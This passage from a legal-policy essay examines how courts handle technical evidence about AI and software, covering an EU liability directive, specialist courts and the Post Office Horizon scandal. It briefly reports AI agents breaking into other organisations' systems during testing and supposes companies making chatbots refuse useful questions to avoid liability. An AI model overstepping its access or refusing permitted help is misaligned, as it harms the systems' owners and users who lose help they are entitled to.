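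Pielke (2026) later made a more serious complaint. In *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, he says that more than 40% of the text in the sections linking extreme weather to climate change was copied or lightly reworded from a 2020 article led by Michael Burger. Burger directs the Columbia centre and also works with the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing oil companies. Copying doesn't make the science wrong, but if Pielke is right, judges were learning about a live dispute partly from one side's lawyer, and the manual should have included a disclosure of that.

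The National Academies kept the chapter on their own website until August. In July, President Trump had ordered officials to look into the academies' federal funding. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that the academies took the chapter down on 7 August during an independent review. They said the review was about their procedures and "not about the validity of climate science", and they expected it to finish by the autumn.

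So peer review by scientists and judges wasn't enough to make official teaching acceptable to people with a great deal to lose from it. The dispute shows that the publisher can give way, but it doesn't prove that judges can't have neutral teaching, because some of the pressure was plainly political. A forensic accountant who often testifies as an expert argued in the National Law Review that the chapter would fail the tests judges apply to witnesses like him. Whether or not he is right, people who write a manual never face cross-examination, and Gertner's remark suggests that they can have more influence than a witness who does.

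Even basic teaching can help one side when the parties disagree about the basics. In the manual's AI chapter, Baker and Hobart say that generative models "compress a dataset into a dense representation", a phrase they take from a web page by IBM, which sells AI. AI companies could easily object to this wording. A judge who picked up the word "compress" from the manual would start the copyright cases leaning slightly towards the authors, although neither IBM nor the chapter's writers seem to have intended this.

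Better disclosure would help more than trying to write a chapter that nobody objects to. The publishers could list every author's and reviewer's clients and funders, and print serious criticisms beside the text with the authors' replies. Judges who rely on a disputed passage could also notify the parties, as they could when they rely on their own research.

### Learning to use AI and learning to judge it

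Judges can also take courses on AI at the National Judicial College in Nevada and compare experiences through the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has worked with NIST, the US standards agency, on papers for judges that cover the basics of AI and what makes a system trustworthy.

Much of the current demand is for help with using AI tools. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained errors after people working for them had used AI for drafting. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, tells them to check a chatbot's output and not to type confidential information into a public one. Judges need this advice, which would have prevented both mistakes.

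It wouldn't help much in the ginkgo case, because a judge can be careful about invented citations and still miss a flaw in an expert's test. To catch such flaws, judges need practice with evidence. A good course could give them two expert reports on the same chatbot, one with a hidden flaw such as testing the wrong model version, and ask which they would exclude and why. It could then have them draft an order telling a company what to preserve.

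Using a chatbot can teach judges something about how to evaluate one, if the exercise is well chosen. Judges who ask the same question twenty times and count the different answers will understand why one replay in court proves little. An afternoon spent learning to summarise documents will mostly teach them that the product is convenient, and if the company that makes it sponsors the session, they may also pick up its vocabulary.

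In 1976 the law professor Henry Manne started short economics courses for judges, with money from businesses and conservative foundations. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended, and economists have since linked attendance to changes in how judges ruled. The courses taught real economics, and no litigant chose the lesson for a particular case. But companies that expect to be in court for decades can benefit from training that influences many judges, even if it isn't aimed at any one case.

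### Courts for technical cases

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in 1967 that the government set up an institution where scientists would settle the scientific part of public disputes. In 1976 a presidential advisory group worked out a trial version, widely known as the "science court". Scientists on each side would argue their case and cross-examine their opponents. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the argument without having a position in it. They would publish a statement of the facts and leave elected officials to decide what to do.

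Nobody set up the court permanently. The governor of Minnesota offered one in the late 1970s to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line. The two sides couldn't agree on its terms, partly because the farmers wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line, as well as about the line's health effects. Their objection applies to the ginkgo case too. Scientists could count how often the chatbot approves a risky combination, but only after somebody decides how much risk makes an answer "dangerous".

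Some patent courts have gone further than Kantrowitz in one respect, because scientists take part in the final judgment. When Germany's Federal Patent Court decides whether a patent is valid, three of the five judges normally have technical training and the other two are lawyers. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers most EU countries, normally adds a technically qualified judge to the panel for such questions. These judges can ask an expert why a test used one setting rather than another and follow the answer without an adviser. Their knowledge may also need updating, since an engineer who left university in 2005 would have learned nothing there about today's language models.

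The German system also shows a risk of having separate courts decide connected questions. An ordinary court decides whether a competitor has infringed a patent, while the Federal Patent Court decides whether the patent is valid. The owner therefore has a reason to describe the invention broadly in the first court and narrowly in the second. Robin Jacob, an English appeal judge, repeated a colleague's comparison of such an owner to an Angora cat, which looks small when its fur is smoothed down and twice the size when it is fluffed up. Similarly, an AI developer could tell a technical panel that its safety filter was a minor extra that nobody should rely on, and later tell a jury that the filter proved how careful the company had been.

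American patent appeals go to the Federal Circuit, which Congress created in 1982. Its judges don't need a technical degree, though some have one. The court also heard the appeals in *Google v Oracle*, because Oracle's lawsuit had originally included patent claims. Alsup, a generalist judge, had ruled that copyright didn't protect Java's declarations. The Federal Circuit overturned him, and later rejected a jury's finding that Google's copying was fair use. The Supreme Court reversed the second decision, which suggests that long experience with patents doesn't guarantee good judgement about software.

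Critics also fear that a small specialist court will come to share the outlook of the people who appear before it most often. Many of the Unified Patent Court's technical judges work part-time and practise as patent attorneys. Conflict rules bar them from cases involving their own clients, but can't remove the outlook they share with a profession that earns its living from patents. An AI court would have a similar problem, because the industry ties that make neutral experts hard to find would also limit the choice of judges.

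Specialisation can also happen without anyone planning it. Judge Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, encouraged patent owners to file their cases in his court in Waco, Texas. By 2021 he was receiving roughly a quarter of all new American patent cases, and in 2022 the chief judge of the district ordered that patent cases filed in Waco be assigned to judges at random. Albright knew the subject and moved quickly, but defendants could reasonably object to their opponents choosing the judge.

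Some courts already hear AI disputes as part of a wider digital caseload. China opened an internet court in Hangzhou in 2017, followed by others in Beijing and Guangzhou, and the Beijing court ruled in 2023 that copyright could protect a picture a user had made with an image generator. Dubai's international financial centre has a court division for the digital economy that covers AI. Maryland has had a special track for business and technology cases since 2003. These courts mostly deal with contracts, copyright and commercial losses, so their experience is of limited use in a case about physical injury.

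A court for all AI harm would have to cover car crashes, missed tumours, unfair hiring and chatbot conversations. The judge in the ginkgo case needs to know injury law and something about blood thinners as well as machine learning, and a specialist in language models might be no better than anyone else at deciding what a careful shop should have done. It would probably be more useful to train a few volunteer judges in each ordinary court and assign the technically difficult cases among them at random. These judges would stay practised in other areas of law, and no company could choose its judge.

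The strongest precedent for a specialist injury court is the American "vaccine court", which Congress created in 1986 because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Its judges, called special masters, decide without a jury whether a vaccine injured someone, and a tax on vaccines pays the compensation. They are lawyers, but they see the same medical questions repeatedly. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and the special masters rejected the claim in test cases in 2009 and 2010 after hearing extensive expert evidence. In many other cases they have much less science to decide, because the law presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time.

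## The case for changing what must be proved

Under the vaccine court's presumption, a person who has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines doesn't have to explain how the vaccine caused it. Some lawmakers and scholars want to treat injuries from AI similarly.

Supporters of this change start from the fact that even a model's developer often can't say why it gave a particular answer. If the ginkgo customer has to explain what the developer can't, she will lose, and companies will do best in court when nobody understands their products. Supporters say the companies should bear the loss, rather than a customer who only asked a question, because they chose to release the chatbot and they earn money from it, hold its records and can buy insurance.

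The burden of proof determines which side loses when a judge is still unsure after hearing all the evidence. Moving it therefore has the greatest effect in cases that courts find hardest to understand.

### What the EU directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It covers products that companies first put on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Software now counts as a product. The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires.

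Some provisions deal with defences that an AI company would likely raise. According to the preamble in the Council of the EU's text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window about possible mistakes isn't enough. A company that still controls its software through updates usually can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release.

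Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely professional, and loss of private data. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if it loses their money.

### The ginkgo claim under Articles 9 and 10

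Suppose the customer lives in Hamburg and the supplement company launches its chatbot in January 2027. The company offers the chatbot under its own name, so it counts as the manufacturer even though it rents the model. The developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The customer can sue the supplement company for the full amount without finding out whose part of the system failed.

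Both companies would probably argue first that her complaint is about information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper whose health column had told her to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The customer would reply that her complaint is about software that produces dangerous answers, not about a printed text. Her argument seems better, but no court has settled the question.

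Under Article 9, which covers disclosure, the customer first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A screenshot, her hospital records and a pharmacist's letter would probably be enough. She could add that the current chatbot gave the same advice in 6 of 20 attempts. Twenty tests of a later version would prove little at trial, but they would help at this stage. The court then orders the companies to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can restrict who sees trade secrets. The companies can also ask for evidence from her, such as her other conversations with the chatbot.

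The preamble says that disclosure can include documents the defendant must create by compiling or sorting what it already holds. The supplement company might have to produce a table of last year's conversations about blood thinners. The court can also require evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. A judge could turn down a huge server log and ask for five pages on what the safety filter was supposed to catch. But the company would write those pages, so they could be as slanted as any tutorial, and the customer's expert should be able to check them against the log.

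Article 10 keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove her case, but requires the court to presume part of it in some circumstances. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction, and a wrong answer about ginkgo that is fluent and polite probably isn't obvious enough to qualify.

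Article 10(4) is the most important provision for machine learning. It applies if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The preamble lists machine learning as one source of that complexity. The claimant must give arguments that the difficulties are excessive, but she doesn't have to prove that they are or explain how the AI system works. If she also shows that the defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it.

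How much this helps depends on the country. A German judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so requiring a claimant to show only that it is likely makes a big difference. Irish courts already ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there.

Suppose the supplement company has overwritten the old chatbot but kept 200 conversations about blood thinners, and in 40 of them the chatbot approved a dangerous combination.

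| Issue | What the customer shows | What the court presumes | How the companies can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Hospital records of the bleed | Nothing | Dispute the records in the usual way |
| Defect, if a company withholds evidence | The company failed to obey the disclosure order | The chatbot was defective | Prove that it was safe enough anyway |
| Defect, if the records are incomplete | She can't test the old version, and the 40 bad replies make a defect likely | The chatbot was defective | Prove that the 200 conversations are unrepresentative, or that she could have proved her case normally |
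| Causation | The chatbot was defective, and bleeding is typical of this defect | The defect caused the bleed | Prove that she was already taking ginkgo before she asked, or that something else caused the bleed |

The best rebuttal might have nothing to do with AI. For example, if an old receipt shows she had been taking the tablets for months, the court doesn't need to know how the model works.

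The developer could also defend itself by showing that the supplement company's instructions caused the defect. Either company could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence should fail here, because pharmacists know about ginkgo and engineers know that chatbots make things up.

### Which countries have enacted it

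Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as having finished. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Sweden will be late, with a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

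The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. A customer in a country without the new law generally can't rely on Article 10 against a chatbot's manufacturer, although judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws may also differ. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, Finland's draft leaves out the word "excessive", so a Finnish claimant might only have to show difficulties. Reed Smith doubts the directive allows this, since it generally forbids rules stricter or more lenient than its own.

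### Flour barrels, exploding bottles and safety rules

Courts inferred fault from accidents long before computers. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court thought the accident itself was enough evidence of carelessness. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The claimant has to show that such accidents don't normally happen without carelessness and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

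Judges know from common experience that barrels don't usually fall out of windows, but they have no similar knowledge about chatbots, and even a careful company's chatbot will sometimes give a bad answer. The inference would work much better for a delivery robot that drives into a parked lorry than for the ginkgo reply. It is also harder to apply when two companies share control of the system.

In *Escola v Coca-Cola* (1944), California's highest court applied the same reasoning to the case of a waitress injured by an exploding bottle. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but he wanted the court to make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without requiring proof of carelessness. American courts later largely adopted his approach.

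A safety rule can also take the place of a technical question. In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the law required health chatbots to give no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000 on a particular test, the judge could just read the result. A rule that requires "appropriate" testing would still leave the judge to decide what testing was appropriate.

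Industry standards are quicker to write than statutes, but the companies themselves often write them. Learned Hand recognised the danger of letting an industry set its own standard in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that a whole industry could be careless, so a company could follow its industry's custom and still lose. Likewise, under the EU directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect, but obeying every such rule doesn't prove that a product is safe.

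### Strict liability and Gabriel Weil's proposals

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting rock with dynamite near a neighbour and keeping a pet tiger. Someone who does either has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. The law treats such activities as "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care.

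Weil wants the same rule for some harms from advanced AI. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of a longer article, he says that a negligence claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that deciding not to build the system doesn't count. Strict liability removes this requirement. It also requires less proof than the EU directive, because the claimant doesn't have to show a defect. If it applied to the ginkgo chatbot, the customer would only have to prove that the advice led to her bleed.

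But a court would first have to decide whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. The judge would need to know whether a serious risk remains no matter how carefully a developer trains and tests its model, which is harder to decide than whether the supplement company should have added an instruction. A shop's chatbot probably wouldn't qualify anyway, because such chatbots are common. Weil suggests instead that legislatures specify which AI harms the rule covers. That seems better, because legislatures can hold hearings and answer the question once for everybody.

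Weil also worries about disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, or that leave nobody to sue. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance and new uses for punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. In a case about a smaller accident, the court would add an amount for the related catastrophe that might have happened. The amount would depend heavily on whether precautions against the smaller accident would also make the catastrophe less likely.

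This part of the plan demands far more technical understanding than an ordinary injury claim. A jury would have to estimate the probability and cost of something that has never happened, and no expert could check the answer by running the chatbot 1,000 times. Weil admits that existing law doesn't allow such damages and that legislatures are more likely than courts to introduce them. Compulsory insurance is more practical because an insurer with its own money at stake would have to judge a system's risks before release, which would spare the court from doing so. However, insurers don't yet have many past losses to calculate from.

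Weil accepts that liability won't deter a catastrophe well unless smaller accidents come first. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he answers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

### Proposals in Brussels and the United States

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims over harm from AI systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, and it was likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that it had. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. The directive could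 have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool.

The European Parliament argued about reviving AI liability rules in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't help an injured person much, since it mainly lets regulators supervise and fine companies and doesn't create a right to compensation. AI agents have also recently broken into other organisations' systems during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says that European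 people and businesses aren't fully protected against such experiments.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let people sue over AI systems under product liability rules. According to PolicyRisk's summary, breaking a safety law would count as a defect, and courts could infer a defect from some incidents. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, sponsors the bill, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, joined him in September 2025. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

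Several state bills would go further but wouldn't help the ginkgo customer, because they protect people who weren't using the system. A New York bill, which was in committee in January 2026 according to BillTrack50, would make developers of models that cost over $100 million to train strictly liable for injuries to non-users. Under a 2025 Rhode Island bill, as the state's General Assembly described it, a developer could avoid liability by showing that its system had met the standard of care for a human doing the same task. Judges have been deciding for centuries what a careful driver or doctor would have done, so they could use that experience instead of learning what a careful model developer does. Another Rhode Island liability bill, introduced in February 2026, would under certain conditions let a court presume a required mental state unless the developer disproved it, according to LegiPlex.

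The Future of Life Institute has written model laws for states to adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would declare the most advanced models to be products and list factors for deciding whether one is defective. The declaration would settle a question that parties often argue at the motion to dismiss.

California has already enacted a narrower rule. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the judge doesn't have to decide what "autonomously" means for a language model. But the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the claimant may need as many experts as before.

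### What the judge still has to understand

None of these rules establishes that the AI system was involved. The ginkgo customer has to prove that this chatbot gave her the advice, and the company may say that she edited the screenshot or used a different chatbot. In a claim over a missed tumour, the hospital's records might not show whether the software had analysed the scan before the doctor decided. In both cases, somebody has to read the logs and explain them to the judge.

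The judge also has to assess the rebuttal. Suppose the supplement company finds a backup of the old chatbot, asks it 100 questions about blood thinners and gets no dangerous replies. The true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If 10,000 customers a year ask such questions, up to 300 could get dangerous advice. The company may also have chosen easy questions. A judge who misses these problems could let a weak test defeat a well-founded presumption, but a judge who distrusts all company tests would turn the presumption into automatic liability.

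The EU's defence for undiscoverable defects could be even harder for a court to assess. The company has to show that nobody in the field could have discovered the defect when the product was released or while the company still controlled it, and much of the knowledge about the newest models stays inside a few companies. A judge might need a neutral expert more for this question than for anything the customer had to prove. Reed Smith reports that Finland avoids the problem by not allowing the defence.

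### Do presumptions punish complexity?

A developer could fairly object that Article 10(4) treats equally dangerous products differently. Two chatbots might give bad advice about medicines equally often, though one looks up combinations in a table that any pharmacist can read and the other uses a language model. A customer who sues over the first must prove the defect in full, while one who sues over the second may only have to show that a defect is likely. The second chatbot's owner therefore faces a greater risk of losing, even if its chatbot helps more people. Companies might respond by making their chatbots refuse to answer useful questions.

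Businesses also want to know in advance what they could be liable for. According to the Tweede Kamer's report on the Dutch bill to adopt the directive, members of the pro-business VVD party said that protection for injured people should be balanced against legal certainty for companies.

The directive's supporters can answer that complexity alone isn't enough for the presumption, because the claimant also has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The preamble justifies the presumption on the grounds that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person, and says that it avoids reversing the burden of proof. The owner of the language model can also reduce the difficulty by keeping old versions, recording conversations and letting the customer's expert run tests. The customer may then be able to prove her case in the ordinary way, and the court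 would have no reason to presume anything.

This answer is weaker when the harm grew out of months of conversation, because the developer may be no better able than the claimant to find out what went wrong. The case for making the company pay then depends more on its decision to sell something it couldn't fully test than on its better information. That is a reasonable ground for liability, but legislators should openly defend it as a choice about who should bear a risk.

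A presumption also rests on a belief about what usually happens, which can be wrong. Article 10 requires courts to presume causation when the damage is typical of the defect. Under the preamble, they should judge this mainly from similar cases, but few of those involve AI. Lawmakers and judges can also put the burden of proof on the wrong side, as critics say English law did by presuming that computers work properly.

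## Documented mistakes in software cases

Critics of the English presumption usually cite the Post Office convictions. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on figures from a faulty computer system called Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there had been only 90 convictions.

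Each of the five views explains failures like this differently. People who would leave it to the parties to teach the court tend to think that courts seldom get technology badly wrong, and that when they do, one side has usually hidden something or couldn't afford an expert. Supporters of amicus briefs worry more about errors that suit both sides. Those who want neutral experts or trained judges think mistakes are common because judges can't tell a good technical answer from a bad one. Those who would change what must be proved blame the legal rules for making the wrong person bear the consequences of ignorance. We can learn a good deal about causes from the known cases, but very little about how often courts go wrong.

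### Horizon and the computer presumption

Subpostmasters run their branches as independent businesses. Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should be holding. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Many paid it out of their savings. Others declared cash they didn't have to balance the accounts and keep trading, and a false declaration was a crime even if no money was actually missing.

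A bug named after Dalmellington in Scotland shows how Horizon could report a shortfall that didn't exist. In 2015 a subpostmistress was moving £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. The screen didn't clear when she accepted the delivery, so she pressed enter again. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, which left her accounts £24,000 short. It could make this error while handling every other transaction that day correctly. Fujitsu later counted 112 cases of the bug at 88 branches, going back to 2010.

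Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer evidence unless someone showed that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the section was causing trouble over harmless faults. For example, one drink-driving prosecution had gone to the House of Lords because the clock in a breath-testing machine was wrong, although nobody doubted the alcohol reading. The commission also accepted that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes.

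Without section 69, judges fell back on an old presumption, previously applied to things like traffic lights, that mechanical devices work properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the result as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not. The defendant has to show only that the software *may* have been faulty, and the side relying on it must then prove that it worked. Even that was hard to do in practice for a subpostmaster, who could see only her own terminal, whereas anyone at a junction can see a broken traffic light. If she told the court that the figures were wrong, the prosecutor could reply that a thief would say the same.

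Civil law had a rule with a similar effect. Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls in his accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he defended himself because he couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to prove the accounts wrong because he had signed them. The judge also found that Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had been working properly in every respect that mattered. Castleton was ordered to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

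Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She had lawyers and an expert, but the expert got only some of the Fujitsu records requested, and the judge refused to stop the case. A Fujitsu engineer, testifying for the prosecution, told the jury about an old bug in the Horizon accounting software, which he said Fujitsu had fixed. The jury didn't hear about a newer bug that had made receipts and payments disagree at about 60 branches, although the Post Office's lawyers had received a note describing it a few days before the trial. The newer bug affected a later version of Horizon, so it can't have caused Misra's shortfall, but it would have badly damaged the claim that Horizon was reliable. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

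Each court saw only one defendant, so none could notice that convictions were running at more than six times the earlier yearly rate. That increase should have made someone suspicious. The Post Office attributed it to Horizon catching thefts that paper accounts had concealed.

Horizon's faults came to light because the subpostmasters found one another. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009, and 555 of them, led by Alan Bates, eventually sued the Post Office together. In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court (2019) decided a list of agreed questions about how Horizon worked and left the individual claims for later. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, and Robert Worden, the Post Office's, examined Fujitsu's internal records, including a log of known errors that the Post Office had resisted handing over. They agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29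 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years in which branches experienced them. The evidence also established that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

Worden argued that the bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses, because Horizon had produced about three million monthly branch accounts and the known errors affected very few of them. Mr Justice Fraser rejected the calculation because the records didn't support its assumptions about how bugs were spread among branches. He called the Post Office's position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", and found that the first version of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that the 2010 version did not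 deserve the confidence the Post Office placed in it.

Supporters of party experts can fairly claim this trial as a success. Green, Donnelly and colleagues, who were barristers for the subpostmasters, stress in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) how much depended on careful expert and factual evidence. Supporters of specialist judges can claim it too, because Fraser headed the High Court's specialist court for technology and construction disputes. But the trial came about twenty years after the first convictions, and costs and funding took roughly £46 million of the £58 million settlement. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others. Parliament quashed most of the rest in May 2024 without examining them one by one.

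### How much was the presumption to blame?

The presumption helped the Post Office, but better disclosure might have prevented many of the convictions even with the presumption in place. Prosecutors already had a duty to hand over material that could help the defence. The Court of Appeal mostly blamed the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose, and said the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating every shortfall as a real loss. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them.

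Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters even if it had still been in force. Courts had accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills were working, and Fujitsu's witnesses kept signing statements in nearly the words of section 69 after its repeal. Under the section, the Post Office would probably have produced a false certificate that Horizon was working properly. The rule would have needed a further safeguard, such as a duty to produce the error log along with the certificate.

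Reform has been slow. The ministry sought views from January to April 2025. It proposed to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, warned the ministry that any reform would need money for expertise and judicial training.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to bring back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew that amendment and, in March, a redrafted one, because the government preferred to change the rules of court. In the March debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief, Lord Arbuthnot read from a minister's letter about other countries.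 France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, yet their criminal courts still function. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it, according to Hansard. Misra's expert had faced that difficulty, and a new presumption wouldn't remove it.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record that on 1 May the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working, which is a reasonable concern when so many prosecutions use phone records or speed cameras. The draft is modest, and Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) describes it as encouraging compliance with existing conditions. One of these requires proof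 that the information a person supplied to a machine was accurate, which does little to address a fault in the software. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change the hearsay rules and so do not include the draft changes.

The presumption therefore remains, and the Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting program some branches used before Horizon. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that an influential group has told the Post Office there is a "clear case" that the Capture convictions are unsafe.

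A presumption that the computer was working correctly would help a court very little in a case about a language model. When the ginkgo chatbot gave its dangerous answer, the computer was running the model exactly as its makers had built it to.

### DNA programs and their source code

If several people have handled a gun, a swab from it contains a mixture of their DNA, and some of the DNA may be too sparse or damaged to read reliably. Laboratories use software to interpret such mixtures. The program compares two explanations, usually that the suspect contributed to the mixture and that an unknown person did instead. It reports a likelihood ratio:

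*probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the DNA data if an unknown person did*

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable under the first explanation, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1. To calculate the two probabilities, the program needs a model of how often real DNA fails to show up, how often stray DNA appears and how common each genetic variant is.

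Courts have generally believed that these programs do what their makers describe. Three programs have tested that belief in different ways.

In 2015, Queensland authorities confirmed that a coding error in STRmix, a widely used program from New Zealand and Australia, had affected 60 criminal cases in the state. The developers said the effect on the ratios was generally small, and the error doesn't seem to have overturned any conviction. The people responsible for the software found and disclosed the error, and the developers publish a list of the faults they discover. Fujitsu also kept a list of faults, but subpostmasters didn't get to see it.

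New York City's medical examiner built the second program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in about 1,350 cases. A Brooklyn judge excluded its results in 2015 because scientists in the field had not generally accepted the method, but other judges admitted them. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read the source code. He found a function that left a stretch of DNA out of the calculation if the frequencies of the variants found there added up to more than 97%. The published description of FST didn't mention this function. The laboratory replied that it had added the function to deal with a glitch and that the effect was minor.

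So the court could establish that the description was incomplete, but whether the function made FST unfair to defendants is still in dispute. Leaving out data can raise or lower a ratio. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on whether scientists accepted the method before admitting FST results. It upheld the conviction because the other evidence was strong.

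TrueAllele, made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, is the third program. In *State v. Pickett*, prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use its analysis of DNA from a gun and a ski mask in a murder case. Corey Pickett's lawyers asked to inspect the source code, about 170,000 lines. The company offered a supervised reading that allowed only handwritten notes and imposed liability of $1 million if the code leaked. It also said a proper reading would take eight and a half years. In 2021 an appeal court ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order, so that Pickett could challenge the program's reliability at a hearing. The judges cited the problems in STRmix and FST as reasons to grant access, but didn't find anything wrong with TrueAllele itself.

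### What testing shows and what reading the code shows

Cybergenetics argued that Pickett didn't need the code because studies had already validated TrueAllele. In a validation study, scientists mix DNA from known people, run the program and count how often it gives a high ratio to somebody who wasn't in the mixture. This is the best way to find out how often the program gives misleading results on samples like those tested, but it is less informative about other kinds. President Obama's science advisers concluded in 2016 that the published studies supported these programs only for mixtures of up to three people, and only if each person had contributed at least a fifth of the DNA. Most of the studies came from the programs' developers.

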